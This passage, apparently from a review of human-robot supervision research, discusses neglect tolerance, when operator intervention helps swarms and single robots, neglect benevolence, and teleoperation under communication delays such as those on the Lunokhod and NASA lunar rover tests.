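The players took advantage of this by spreading the robots around the maze, waiting for a goal to appear near one of them, and guiding that robot to it. Crandall and colleagues call this a "zone defense", after the tactic in team sports. The players ignored robots with no goal nearby. An idle robot has a performance of zero by the usual measure, but here it was useful because it might be close to the next goal. The model had also used the average distance a robot would have to travel to convert its predictions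 into times, and waiting near the likely goals would have shortened that distance.

Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) conclude in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* that operators may completely change how they manage a team when the workload becomes too high. Whether they can do so depends on the task. Players could leave robots idle with little loss of performance because another robot could do the same work. If each robot had been inspecting a different building, ignoring one would have left its building uninspected, and the model's pessimistic prediction might have been right.

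### When nobody tells the operator to return

In the maze simulations, the software told operators when to return to a neglected robot. Outside such experiments, operators often have to notice for themselves that a robot needs help. In the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, 16 people solved arithmetic problems while guiding a simulated robot that occasionally got stuck. Without an alarm, they took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stuck robot when it was following waypoints than when they were steering it themselves. Adding an audible alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

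These robots stood idle for no more than about three seconds on average, but each person had only one robot and one competing task. When Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four aircraft, the delays from unnoticed problems were far longer. Laboratory neglect curves describe robots whose operators return on schedule, so a robot may do worse when its operator has to notice the problem first.

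How a robot performs during neglect also depends on what it does when its instructions run out. In another of the four experiments, 11 people played a game in which each used three robots to chase three opponents through a maze. At random times they had to switch to Tetris and could neither watch nor command the robots. The researchers counted how often at least one robot had an opponent within range of its sonar.

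In one version, the player could send the whole team to a location, where the robots stopped. The few players who used this command did well while they were paying attention but badly during the interruptions. In another version, the robots automatically began to wander after the move and followed any opponent they met. Compared with robots that had these automatic behaviors but no team command, they made fewer contacts while the player was paying attention and many more while the player was away. The versions differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. But a robot's performance need not drop to zero if it has something useful to do after its last instruction.

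### Robots that people could not safely ignore

All these tests required people to neglect a robot on purpose, and the robots were either simulated or driving in a building nobody else was using. Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies, in *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, worked with a real robot outdoors. They knew of the Brigham Young measurements but wrote that they could not risk repeating them, because unseen obstacles or traffic might damage a robot while its user looked away.

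The three JPL researchers measured what share of the time the user operated the controls. One experienced user drove a tracked robot over an easy course on paved roads and a harder one with grass, curbs and stairs. He made two runs on each course by teleoperation and two with more autonomous behaviors, such as driving to a waypoint and climbing stairs.

| Course and control | Share of time spent operating the controls | Average length of an autonomous stretch |
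|---|---|---|
| Easy, teleoperation | 92% and 99% | none |
| Easy, more autonomous | 26% and 30% | 15 and 19 seconds |
| Hard, teleoperation | 79% and 81% | none |
| Hard, more autonomous | 45% and 51% | 10 and 13 seconds |

Autonomy greatly reduced the work at the controls, but the user still watched the robot's video throughout every run. The robot could not detect drops such as the edge of a sunken planter, and it could not tell that a car was moving. At one point the user had to cancel a waypoint to keep the robot out of a planter. Morfopoulos and colleagues call the need for constant attention "a critical flaw" in any real application.

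Estimating fan-out from records of mouse clicks can overstate it. This user could run only one robot because he could not look away from it. The 26% figure would imply that he could run nearly four, but only if his attention had been free whenever his hands were.

The risk of damage also challenges Crandall's assumption that an operator could always bring a robot back to peak performance, however long it had been alone. The laboratory curves depend on this assumption, which is reasonable in a simulated maze, where the worst outcome is a robot in the wrong place. But a robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs may not recover at all. When a robot faces that kind of risk, its average performance after 30 seconds is less important than the chance that it has destroyed itself by then, and none of the Brigham Young tests measured that chance.

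The curves also cover only navigation and short absences. No lockout in the main simulation lasted longer than a minute. Extending the curves to an hour's absence would be guesswork, because by then a robot might have long since stopped safely, or a small error might have become serious.

### Few newer measurements

Robots navigate much better now than they did in 2005, so these durations are probably out of date. But few researchers since 2023 seem to have measured how performance declines under neglect. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviews research on systems in which one person controls several robots, and describes information about such systems as scarce.

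Several recent experiments draw operators' attention away from robots, but they mainly study the effect on the operator. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) had 39 people monitor remote robots and interrupted them with either a robot fault to correct or an unrelated messaging task. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people who assisted automated vehicles while doing a memory task took longer to complete the assistance, but not significantly longer to react. Such results help estimate interaction time but do not show what a vehicle does while it has no help.

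*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) comes closer, with a simulated search for a trapped victim. Participants had to drive a robot to the victim and back. At one point they also had to compare pairs of objects, which could lead them to neglect the robot. At another point, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its autonomous navigation worse. They kept the two disturbances from overlapping. This made each one easier to study, but it excluded the situation in which neglect is most dangerous, when a robot's navigation fails while its operator is busy.

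Perkins and colleagues' work on fan-out is the most direct continuation of the Brigham Young research. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested their model in a new setting with varied surroundings and robot behaviors, and again found it more accurate than two older models. The model predicts how many robots a person can run, but not how each robot's performance falls.

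## When does human intervention beat leaving the agent alone?

A neglect curve shows how much a robot's performance drops once its operator looks away, but not whether the operator's next command will help. A robot that has slowed down may be finding its way around an obstacle, and an operator who takes over then may only interrupt it. Experimenters can only tell whether intervention is worthwhile by running the same robot on the same task with and without human input.

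The comparison also has to count the operator's time, which could go to something else. An intervention pays off only if

result with intervention − result without it > value of the operator's time elsewhere

Suppose 30 seconds of help gets one robot to its goal a minute sooner. That is worthwhile if the operator has nothing else to do, but if three other robots stand idle during those 30 seconds, the team loses 90 seconds of work to gain 60.

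Few experiments compare human intervention with leaving the agent entirely alone. Most compare a robot that a person steers with one that a person only directs, so both conditions involve human input.

### Switching between joystick and autopilot

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) at the University of Birmingham, in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, had 23 people take a simulated robot through a small maze and back under three arrangements. In one, they steered the robot using only a joystick. In another, which the researchers call autonomy, they clicked a destination on the map and the robot planned a route and drove there. In the third, they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button.

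The researchers impaired the robot and distracted the operator at different times. In one part of the maze, they added random noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made it worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another part, the operator had to look at ten cards and say whether the two objects on each were the same object rotated. The researchers told the operator to put the cards before the driving. Each disruption happened once on the way out and once on the way back.

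| | Joystick only | Clicked destinations | Free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions per run | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time with 10 s added per collision | 454 s | 490 s | 419 s |
| Workload rating (higher is harder) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

People who could switch between driving the robot with a joystick and letting it drive itself finished 70 seconds sooner than those who could only click destinations, with equally few collisions. They finished only 16 seconds sooner than those who had only the joystick, but had about two fewer collisions per run. Most of the joystick collisions happened when people tried to drive and do the card task at the same time. People who could switch were able to let the robot drive during the card task and take over when its scanner was unreliable.

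None of these robots was entirely neglected. A person chose every destination in the autonomy arrangement, and if the robot got stuck in a corner, the experimenter told that person to free it with the joystick. The joystick's 70-second gain is therefore over a robot that already had occasional help. The gain over a robot left entirely alone would probably have been larger, since one that stayed stuck in a corner would never have finished. But the robot's scanner failed twice on every run, and an autopilot that failed less often would give the operator less to improve.

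Having a robot to get back to also slowed people's work on the cards by roughly a fifth, even when the robot could drive itself. People needed 33 seconds for a set of ten cards when they had no robot to look after, and 39 to 42 seconds when they did. The times with a robot did not differ significantly across the three arrangements.

A later Birmingham experiment tested whether the robot should be able to change modes too. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, ten people did all the switching themselves, while ten others shared it with software that compared the robot's progress with what an expert would achieve. The groups did equally well at navigation, although groups this small could easily miss a modest difference. All of the operators were also trained and at the controls, and software that can take over should matter more when the operator has not noticed a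 problem or is not there. People were still improving after five runs, so trials with little practice may understate how much an experienced operator can contribute.

More intervention does not always improve results. In a pilot study with eight people, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Health Indicator*, added a colored bar to the operator's screen that went from green to red as the robot's performance deteriorated. People drove manually for 65% of the time that the robot was in poor condition with the bar, compared with 45% without it. Yet the runs took about the same time (174 and 175 seconds), and accuracy on a side task fell from 95% to 90%. The extra driving may have made a breakdown less likely, as the instructions asked. The robot spent less of its time in poor condition with the bar, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance. It could also be due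 to the arenas, which were different for each version of the screen.

### Letting the robot drive

Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, asked what happens when the human drives less. In "safe" mode, a person drove and the robot only prevented collisions. In "shared" mode, the robot drove, but the person could briefly take over by moving the joystick.

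In the first experiment, 107 visitors to a science exposition each had one minute to find five objects. Those using shared mode found 2.87 on average, and those using safe mode found 2.35. The visitors were 14 years old on average and had no practice, so the result mainly shows that this robot drove better than a beginner.

Bruemmer and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether the robot had helped only because a single person had too much to do. In each of 20 teams of six, two people worked the camera, two drove and two navigated. The teams took 467 seconds to find three mannequins in shared mode and 641 in safe mode, so the robot's driving was still an advantage when nobody was overloaded. Shared mode also saved human time, taking about 47 person-minutes per search instead of 64.

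The shared-mode teams also made fewer errors. The joystick vibrated when someone pushed the robot toward an obstacle, which happened 17 times per search in shared mode and 25 times in safe mode. Most of that difference comes from the shorter searches. The teams made 2.2 errors per minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode.

Less human driving was better than more. Neither experiment used the robot's fully autonomous mode, so the results do not show whether no human driving would have been even better.

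In an earlier test of the same system, the robot began to free itself automatically when it got stuck, and some users, not understanding what it was doing, fought it for control. The designers changed the software so that the robot asks permission first. This works while someone is watching, but a neglected robot will stay stuck until somebody answers.

### Swarms with and without an operator

Experiments with robot swarms come closer to the full comparison. A swarm is a large group of simple robots with no central controller, in which each robot follows rules for reacting to its neighbors. Because a swarm can act without human input, researchers can run it without an operator and see how well it performs.

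*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared human-controlled and autonomous robot swarms in a simulated foraging task. Thirty-two people commanded swarms of 50 to 200 robots, while other swarms ran with no operator. In open space, even simple autonomous swarms outperformed the people. Those swarms did much worse among complex obstacles, while the people did about as well as they had in the open.

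People's results also depended on how they gave commands. Some selected a group of robots and told it what to do, and others placed beacons that changed the behavior of any robot nearby. Selecting groups generally worked better, especially with larger swarms. When human input does badly in a trial, the cause may therefore be a poor interface more than poor judgment.

In another search task, the swarm could either spread out by itself or go to points that the operator chose. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, found that some human influence was necessary in environments with many obstacles and narrow passages, but that past a certain point more influence made the swarm perform worse. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in their survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, report that the operators in this experiment did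 best when they mixed the two modes.

Both experiments suggest that human help is most valuable in cluttered surroundings. This fits the neglect curves from Brigham Young University, which show that the performance of robots left alone dropped soonest in complex mazes.

### What a person can add

In their survey, Kolling and colleagues give three reasons why an autonomous swarm might still benefit from an operator. The operator can recognize and compensate for shortcomings in the robots' programming, and may have information the robots lack. The operator's goals may also have changed since the robots set out.

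Human intervention can help when the robots' rules don't cover a situation, such as passing through a narrow doorway. Rules that spread robots evenly over open ground include no plan for getting a group through a gap, but a person looking at a map can see the gap and send some robots through. Operators of single robots also spot dead ends, often before the software does. Help can be useful even when it is very occasional. The survey describes an ocean swarm whose operators could exchange data with the robots only when the robots surfaced. The operators used those moments to correct courses that sensing errors and currents had altered.

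A swarm that works as designed can still choose badly because it lacks information. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated robots that choose a site much as honeybees choose a nest. Scouts explore, return to a central hub and recruit others to the sites they found. The swarm picked the best site in 95% of runs in one layout, but in only 55% when poorer sites stood between the hub and the good ones, because a scout turns back to report the first site it meets. An operator who knows what lies farther out could send scouts past the poor sites.

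Human intervention also helps when the goal changes, even if the robot is working properly. If a rescue team decides to search a different building, a robot that keeps searching the old one contributes nothing. Better software will remove many shortcomings and better sensors will supply some of the missing information, but someone will still have to tell the robot when the plan changes.

### When it pays to wait

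Even a correct command can come too early. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied systems that do better if the operator waits before giving the next command, a property they call neglect benevolence. A swarm may improve for a while after a command because its robots need time to agree, whereas research on neglect tolerance assumes that a robot's performance declines while it is unattended.

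When an operator orders a flock of robots to turn north, each robot misjudges the direction a little, so the robots compare headings with their neighbors and gradually settle on a common one. If the operator orders another turn before they have settled, new errors add to the old ones. Robots on different headings drift apart, and those that lose sight of each other can no longer correct each other. The flock may then split, and the operator has to regroup it before going on, so the task takes longer than if the operator had waited.

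Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. Suppose a swarm is moving into one formation when the operator decides on another. The operator wants the swarm to reach the new formation as soon as possible, counting any time spent waiting to give the command. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear dynamical systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to give the command. In the simplest linear system, a robot's speed is proportional to its distance from its goal.

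A made-up example with one robot on a straight track shows how waiting can help. Each second the robot covers about a tenth of the distance that remains to its goal. It has just set off for a point 20 meters away when the operator decides that it should stop at 10 meters instead. If the operator gives the new command after t seconds, the total time until the robot settles within 10 centimeters of the new goal is

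t + 10 × ln(distance from the new goal at time t / 0.1)

with distances in meters. The formula holds as long as the robot is still more than 10 centimeters from the new goal when the command arrives.

| New command given after | Total time to settle at the new goal |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 46 s |
| 5 s | 36 s |
| 6.9 s | 7 s |
| 10 s | 43 s |
| 15 s | 55 s |

The robot moves faster when its goal is farther away. Left alone, it reaches the new goal, at 10 meters, after about 7 seconds, and a command at that moment stops it there. An immediate command makes it slow down much sooner and creep toward the new goal. But if the old goal had been in the opposite direction, every second of waiting would have carried the robot farther from the new one, and an immediate command would have been best. Proving that neglect benevolence exists therefore doesn't show that waiting always helps.

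In a swarm, the same thing can happen to the positions of many robots at once. Errors in a formation fade at different rates: two neighbors that are too close together may correct their spacing quickly, whereas two halves of the swarm that are too far apart take much longer. The slowest error determines how long the whole formation takes. While the swarm is still moving into the old formation, its two halves may pass through the right distance for the new one. If the operator commands the new formation at that moment, only the quick corrections remain, whereas an earlier command would leave the slow one as well.

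Later accounts describe the theorem more broadly. Li, Nam and colleagues (2018) write in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that it covers all linear time-invariant systems, meaning linear systems whose rules stay the same over time. Kolling (2017) lists only the stable ones in the slides *human swarm interaction overview*. The 2014 wording, "a class of linear dynamical systems", is the safest to rely on.

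Even the broad version of the theorem does not cover many real swarms. When robots can sense only nearby neighbors, the connections between them change as they move, and the system is no longer linear. The theorem helps explain why waiting can work, but the operator of such a swarm cannot use it to work out how long to wait.

### Forty robots and a ten-second delay

In the 2012 experiment, Walker and colleagues had 21 people search an open area of 100 by 100 meters with this kind of flock, made up of 40 simulated robots. The area held 40 targets, and a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together was important.

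Operators could stop the robots or give them a new direction. Each robot misread the direction by a random amount, then averaged its heading with those of its neighbors every two seconds. Operators could also switch on a rule that pushed robots apart when they were too close and drew them together when they were too far apart. The rule was off after each new direction because the extra movement would have made it harder for the robots to estimate one another's headings.

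Each person did three searches, one of them without delay. In the other two, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture took 10 seconds to come back, so the operator saw the effect of a command after 20 seconds. In one of the delayed searches, the screen also showed a prediction of where each robot would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
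| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is a graph-theory measure that is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the links between robots improve.

Because the delay made operators wait, the swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues count this as evidence of neglect benevolence, but the delayed operators also found fewer targets, so the better condition of the swarm did not improve the outcome of the search. The search with the predictive display is better evidence, because operators gave about a third fewer commands than they did without delay and still found nearly as many targets. The small difference in targets could be due to chance.

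Operators who switched on the spacing rule after most commands covered more ground, but their swarms strayed further from the intended direction. Operators who seldom used it gave the robots time to agree on a heading, which happened after 74% of their commands, but they covered less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets. This task had no single right moment to step in, because waiting improved the swarm's heading but worsened its spacing.

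The 2015 survey makes the stronger claim that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust. The averages in the table do not show this, since people gave the most commands and found the most targets when there was no delay. To settle this, an experiment would have to vary how long operators wait while keeping the delay the same.

### Can people learn the right moment?

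Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested whether people can learn good timing. Participants watched a simulated swarm move into one formation and chose when to order the next. They learned to give the order at close to the best time. A display showing the quantities the robots were trying to agree on could improve their results.

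Li and colleagues report that when people mistimed a command, they almost always gave it too early. In the robot-on-a-track example, the robot takes 36 seconds instead of 7 if the command comes two seconds too early. That loses most of the possible gain but is still faster than the 46 seconds it takes after an immediate command. Even an impatient operator may therefore do better by waiting a little than by not waiting at all.

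This impatience may not be limited to swarms. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* on how people work with automation. One laboratory experiment in their review showed that people operating a machine far more capable than they are feel they contribute too little and may intervene more often than they need to.

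If people give commands too early, a computer could work out the timing for them, as Nagavalli and colleagues proposed in 2014. Li and colleagues tried a related kind of help with 21 people, who guided ten simulated robots around obstacles by planning a sequence of behaviors, such as flocking east or gathering together, and deciding how long each should last. Eleven of them could use software that found the best behaviors for the durations they had chosen.

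The software made no significant difference overall. The group that had it completed 74% of the maps and the group without it 77%, and their routes were about equally long. People used it for only a quarter of their sequences. It could take eight seconds to respond, and its suggestions sometimes left an obstacle between the swarm and the goal. Frequent users did produce shorter routes, but they chose to use it, so they may have been better planners to begin with. The software also left the timing to people, who tend to get it wrong.

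### Commands that override the swarm

A well-timed command does not help if the command is a mistake. Ashcraft and colleagues gave the operator in their honeybee simulation beacons of two strengths. A weak beacon attracted most of the exploring robots that came near it. A strong beacon also drew robots out of the hub, and those robots ignored any site outside its range.

The researchers then simulated a stubborn operator who had false information about which site was best and kept placing beacons at the wrong one. This operator could make the swarm choose any site, however bad, by using strong beacons, but with weak beacons the swarm more often chose the best site.

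In another simulation, the operator was right about the best site but did not know that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones. A real operator might have noticed that robots were not coming back, but the simulated one kept sending them. Still, the losses show the danger of telling robots to disregard what they find for themselves.

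Weak influence also has a drawback, because an operator who knows of a good site behind several poor ones may be unable to get the robots there. The ideal system would follow the operator's good commands and resist the bad ones. In the master's thesis *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Ashcraft (2019) built software to adjust the operator's influence automatically. It seemed to work when a program simulated the operator, but failed with real people.

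### The operator who comes back

In most of these experiments, the operator watched the whole time or looked away only briefly. An operator who returns after a longer absence may know less about the situation than the robot does. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening around a machine and what is likely to happen next.

In the research Vu and colleagues reviewed, more automation lowers the operator's workload but also reduces situation awareness and makes failures more likely to go unnoticed. Nam, Li and colleagues (2018) add that an operator of a highly automated system may no longer be able to do the task independently, and so may be worse at judging how well the system is doing it. Because of these problems, researchers have often recommended a medium level of automation.

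That recommendation assumes the operator is nearby and has attention to spare. The crossing neglect curves suggest that more automation is better when the operator is away for a long time.

The review also reports that people taking control back from a machine respond more slowly if they are doing several things at once, and take longer over the change when they feel no time pressure. A slow takeover is not always a poor one, since a person with time may look around first. The delay may also come after the person has reacted, as it did in the study of remote assistance for automated vehicles, so measuring reaction time alone can miss most of it.

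Short absences may do little harm if the display is good, as Crandall's maze experiments suggested. But a screen that shows where the robot is now may not show how it got there. An operator who returns to find a robot facing a wall cannot tell from its position whether it has just arrived or has spent an hour trying to get past, and the sensible command depends on which of these happened.

Vu and colleagues write that people who rely on an automated system may also lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, and then have trouble responding when the system fails. The better an agent works alone, the less practice its operator gets, and the remaining failures are likely to be unusual. Their review draws on research in settings such as aviation and nuclear power, so it shows that the problem is widespread but gives no figure for how quickly robot operators lose skill.

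A returning operator may do best to watch the robot for a while before intervening if it is still making progress, but watching a stuck robot wastes time. Chiou and colleagues assume that people can tell when they need to intervene, provided they understand both the system and the situation. An operator who has just returned may know the system very well but still have little understanding of the situation.

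## What does a communication delay do to remote control?

When an operator controls a robot over a delayed link, the screen shows where the robot was a moment ago, and the operator's correction will reach it later still. People who steer as if the picture were current tend to overshoot, and most soon learn to make a small move, stop, and wait to see the result. This works, but each wait lasts at least one round-trip delay. The waits are a nuisance when the robot is on the Moon, and can stretch a few minutes of driving into most of a working day when it is on Mars.

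### Why a late picture causes overshoot

Suppose an operator moves a robot arm toward a mark at 2 centimeters per second, with a round-trip delay of 3 seconds, and releases the control when the screen shows the arm at the mark. The arm keeps moving on the screen for 3 more seconds and stops 6 centimeters past the mark. If the operator reverses at the same speed and again releases the control when the arm appears to be at the mark, it stops 6 centimeters off on the other side. Moving at half the speed would halve the overshoot but double the travel time.

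Slowing down near the mark helps only if the operator does it gently enough. Assume that the arm's speed is always proportional to the gap on the screen:

speed = k × gap on the screen

The arm's motion depends on k, the rate at which the operator closes the visible gap, multiplied by the round-trip delay. If the product is below about 0.37 (1/e), the arm settles without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), it overshoots and swings back and forth by less each time, and above 1.57 the swings grow. To avoid overshoot with a 3-second delay, the operator can close no more than about 12% of the visible gap per second. With a 20-minute delay, the limit is about 2% per minute.

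*Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes the same two effects in control engineering terms. The delay makes everything happen late and limits how quickly the loop of operator and machine can correct errors. A tracking experiment with a human operator supported the analysis.

### Moving a little and waiting

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, timed people doing a simple task with a remote gripper under delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. The gripper could move in two directions and close on a small block. Sheridan and Ferrell concluded that, under certain circumstances, measurements made without a delay could predict how long the task would take with a delay.

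Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the work to more complex tasks. Most operators adopted what he called a "move-and-wait" strategy without anyone suggesting it. They made a movement without feedback, held still for one delay until the screen caught up, and then made the next. Because they did this so consistently, the time for a task follows roughly from a simple sum:

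time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

More precise tasks require more waits. Ferrell found that the number of waits rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to move to the error the task allows. Halving the allowed error or doubling the distance therefore adds about the same number of waits each time.

Ferrell's gripper was very simple, so it was unclear whether the result would apply to a more realistic arm. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested one that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version, and half of the 360 trials had a 3.5-second delay. Black delayed the operator's view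 by running videotape from one recorder to a second one 26 inches away.

All three students alternated between moving and waiting without being told to. At first their movements were too large in every direction, but the overshoot shrank with practice. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black calls the factor of ten a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different factor. By Ferrell's sum, a task that takes 5 seconds without a delay and needs 12 waits of 3.7 seconds takes about 49 seconds. When Black plotted average completion times against the average number of waits, the points lay close to a straight line, as expected from Ferrell's work.

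The delay did the most harm at the end of each task, when the student had to line up the object and release it. In the plate task, a smaller hole made little difference to the completion time without the delay but increased it significantly with the delay. The delay affected large movements less because the students could make them in one go without much care.

Waiting also caused problems that the sum does not include. The students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and their hands drifted. Even breathing could spoil a precise alignment. Without delay, they had judged depth on the flat screen by moving the arm quickly back and forth around the target. The delay made this impossible because they could not see each movement until 3.5 seconds later. Black recommended a brake to hold the control still during waits.

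He also suggested showing force on the screen, because operators sometimes pressed the gripper into the table without realizing it and then wasted several moves trying to free it. Some remote arms push back on the operator's hand instead, but Ferrell had shown that this can make the system unstable when there is a delay. The late push, which is harder to ignore than an old picture, moves the operator's hand, and the arm then copies that movement.

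### Driving on the Moon from Earth

The Soviet Union was already driving a rover on the Moon when Black finished his thesis in December 1970. Lunokhod 1 had landed the month before, and Lunokhod 2 followed in January 1973. Neither rover could drive itself. According to Spaceflight Histories, two crews of five alternated in two-hour shifts. In each crew, one man drove with a joystick, and the others navigated, pointed the antenna, monitored the rover's systems and commanded the crew.

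Accounts of the delay differ, probably because they cover different parts of it. Spaceflight Histories gives three seconds for the radio signal to travel to the Moon and back. The astronomy program StarDate gives more than four seconds between sending a command and seeing the rover respond, and SpaceNews reports visual delays of up to 20 seconds. The cameras sent a single frame every 7 to 20 seconds, so the driver often waited longer for the next picture than for the signal.

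Lunokhod 1 had a top speed of 2 kilometers per hour, one-ninth of the Apollo astronauts' rover's 18, according to the American Astronomical Society's *This Month in Astronomical History* (2022). At that speed, it would cover less than 2 meters in three seconds but 11 meters in 20, so a driver could pass over a crater or rock between one picture and the next. Sending pictures more often would have helped more than any possible reduction in the signal's travel time.

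The rovers nevertheless covered a lot of ground. Lunokhod 1's designers planned for 90 days, but it drove more than 10 kilometers in 11 months, according to the Space.com article *Lunokhod 1*. Lunokhod 2 drove 36.4 kilometers in about four months, according to the American Astronomical Society, though The Planetary Society's *Trundling Across the Moon* gives a revised estimate of about 39. The Apollo 17 astronauts drove 35.9 kilometers in three days.

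Delay explains only part of that difference. The astronauts also had a much faster vehicle, and Lunokhod 2 spent part of its four months shut down during the cold lunar nights. Still, the Lunokhods show that trained crews can drive by joystick for months across a delay of several seconds. Randel Lindemann, the lead mechanical engineer for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, told Astronomy that the Lunokhods "were simply teleoperated" but that "we can't do that with Mars at all", because the delay is more than 20 minutes.

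### Newer measurements

Even the Moon's shorter delay slows remote control. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) compared driving a rover on the far side of the Moon from Earth with driving it from a space station near the Moon. The experiment simulated the first with a video delay of 2.6 seconds and the second with one of 0.4 seconds or less. Exploration took two and a half times as long with the longer delay. The delays expected for the Artemis missions are longer still, so the real slowdown could be larger.

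In *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, Litaker, Beaton and colleagues (2025) tested some of these longer delays. NASA wanted to know whether an operator on Earth could drive an Artemis rover 6 kilometers in 24 hours. In April 2023, eight people drove a simulated rover near the Moon's south pole with no delay and with a 4-second delay. A second test in August used delays of 6 and 8 seconds.

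Everyone drove through all six types of terrain at every delay. With a delay, they drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a much higher workload. People drove in similar ways without a delay, but at 4 seconds they used three different strategies. At 6 and 8 seconds, they relied more on cruise control and came to prefer a steady speed of about 1 to 1.5 kilometers per hour. At that speed, they could cover 6 kilometers in four to six hours without interruptions.

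Instead of moving and waiting, a driver can keep the rover moving slowly. It then travels only about 2 to 3 meters during an 8-second delay, so a driver who can see further ahead than that has time to steer around a rock. But slowing down helped only up to a point, as the drivers found the rover harder to control at 0.4 to 0.8 kilometers per hour than at higher speeds.

The two NASA tests do not show clearly how performance changes with delay. Drivers in April had about 30 minutes of training, while those in August had about three hours at each delay. The August drivers could also limit the rover's response to the joystick and see a circle on the map showing where the rover could go. These advantages may have hidden some of the harm to performance from the longer delays. Even so, the drivers estimated that an operator would need at least 20 to 100 hours of training to do just part of the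 job.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied delay in the person's reactions rather than in the communication link. Their robot carries a load and follows a person walking nearby. The person indicates the route by walking it, and slows down or waits if the robot falls behind. In simulation, Liu and colleagues delayed the person's response to the robot's movements by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds. They used routes that the person could walk but the robot could not, so the robot had to find a way around.

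The robot's success rate, which was 98.7% without added delay, changed less than the share of runs in which it lost track of the person or stalled. Recording only whether the robot finished would therefore have missed most of the delay's effect. At every delay tested, the robot also lost track or stalled less often than the alternatives. But its sensor data was never delayed, and it predicted the person's behavior only one second ahead, so we can infer little from this result about steering a distant robot by delayed video.

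### Checking every move or sending them all at once

Moving and waiting becomes impractical at long delays because each wait gets longer while the amount of useful work stays the same. Imagine a task that takes 20 moves of 10 seconds each. If the operator checks the result of each move before sending the next, and the last one before calling the task finished, then

total time = 20 × (10 seconds + round-trip delay)

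| Round-trip delay | Total time | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 seconds | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 300 seconds | 33% |
| 20 minutes | about 6.7 hours | 99% |

These totals leave out the operator's thinking time and assume every move succeeds. With the 20-minute delay, the robot is idle for all but 200 seconds, even if the operator never looks away from the screen.

The operator could instead send all 20 moves in one batch and see the final result after about 23 minutes, but nobody would check the robot's position between moves. If each move succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 0.95 per move, it is about 36%.

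The consequences of a failure depend on whether the robot can detect it. Suppose the robot stops safely after a failed move and reports back, and the operator then resends that move and the rest of the list. The task would take about 32 minutes on average at a reliability of 0.98 and 45 minutes at 0.95. Even the less reliable robot would finish far sooner than one that waits for approval after every move.

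A robot that cannot detect a failed move will carry out the remaining moves from the wrong place. For example, a rover whose wheels slipped might stop a meter short, turn too early and drive into the rock its operator had planned to avoid. The operator would see this only after it had happened.

Longer lists of commands are more likely to fail. With a success rate of 0.98 per move, a list of 100 moves has only a 13% chance of running without a failure. Enabling the robot to correct its own mistakes helps much more. If it could correct nine out of ten failures, a success rate of 0.95 per move would become 0.995, and the chance of completing a list of 20 moves would rise from 36% to 90%. Robots controlled over long delays therefore need on-board sensing and correction as well as longer command lists.

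The calculation assumes that moves fail independently, which is a simplification. Small position errors add up, so later moves may fail more often than earlier ones. A patch of soft sand may also cause several failures in the same batch. If failures cluster like this, more batches will have no failures than the calculation predicts.

### Remedies, from the shortest delays to the longest

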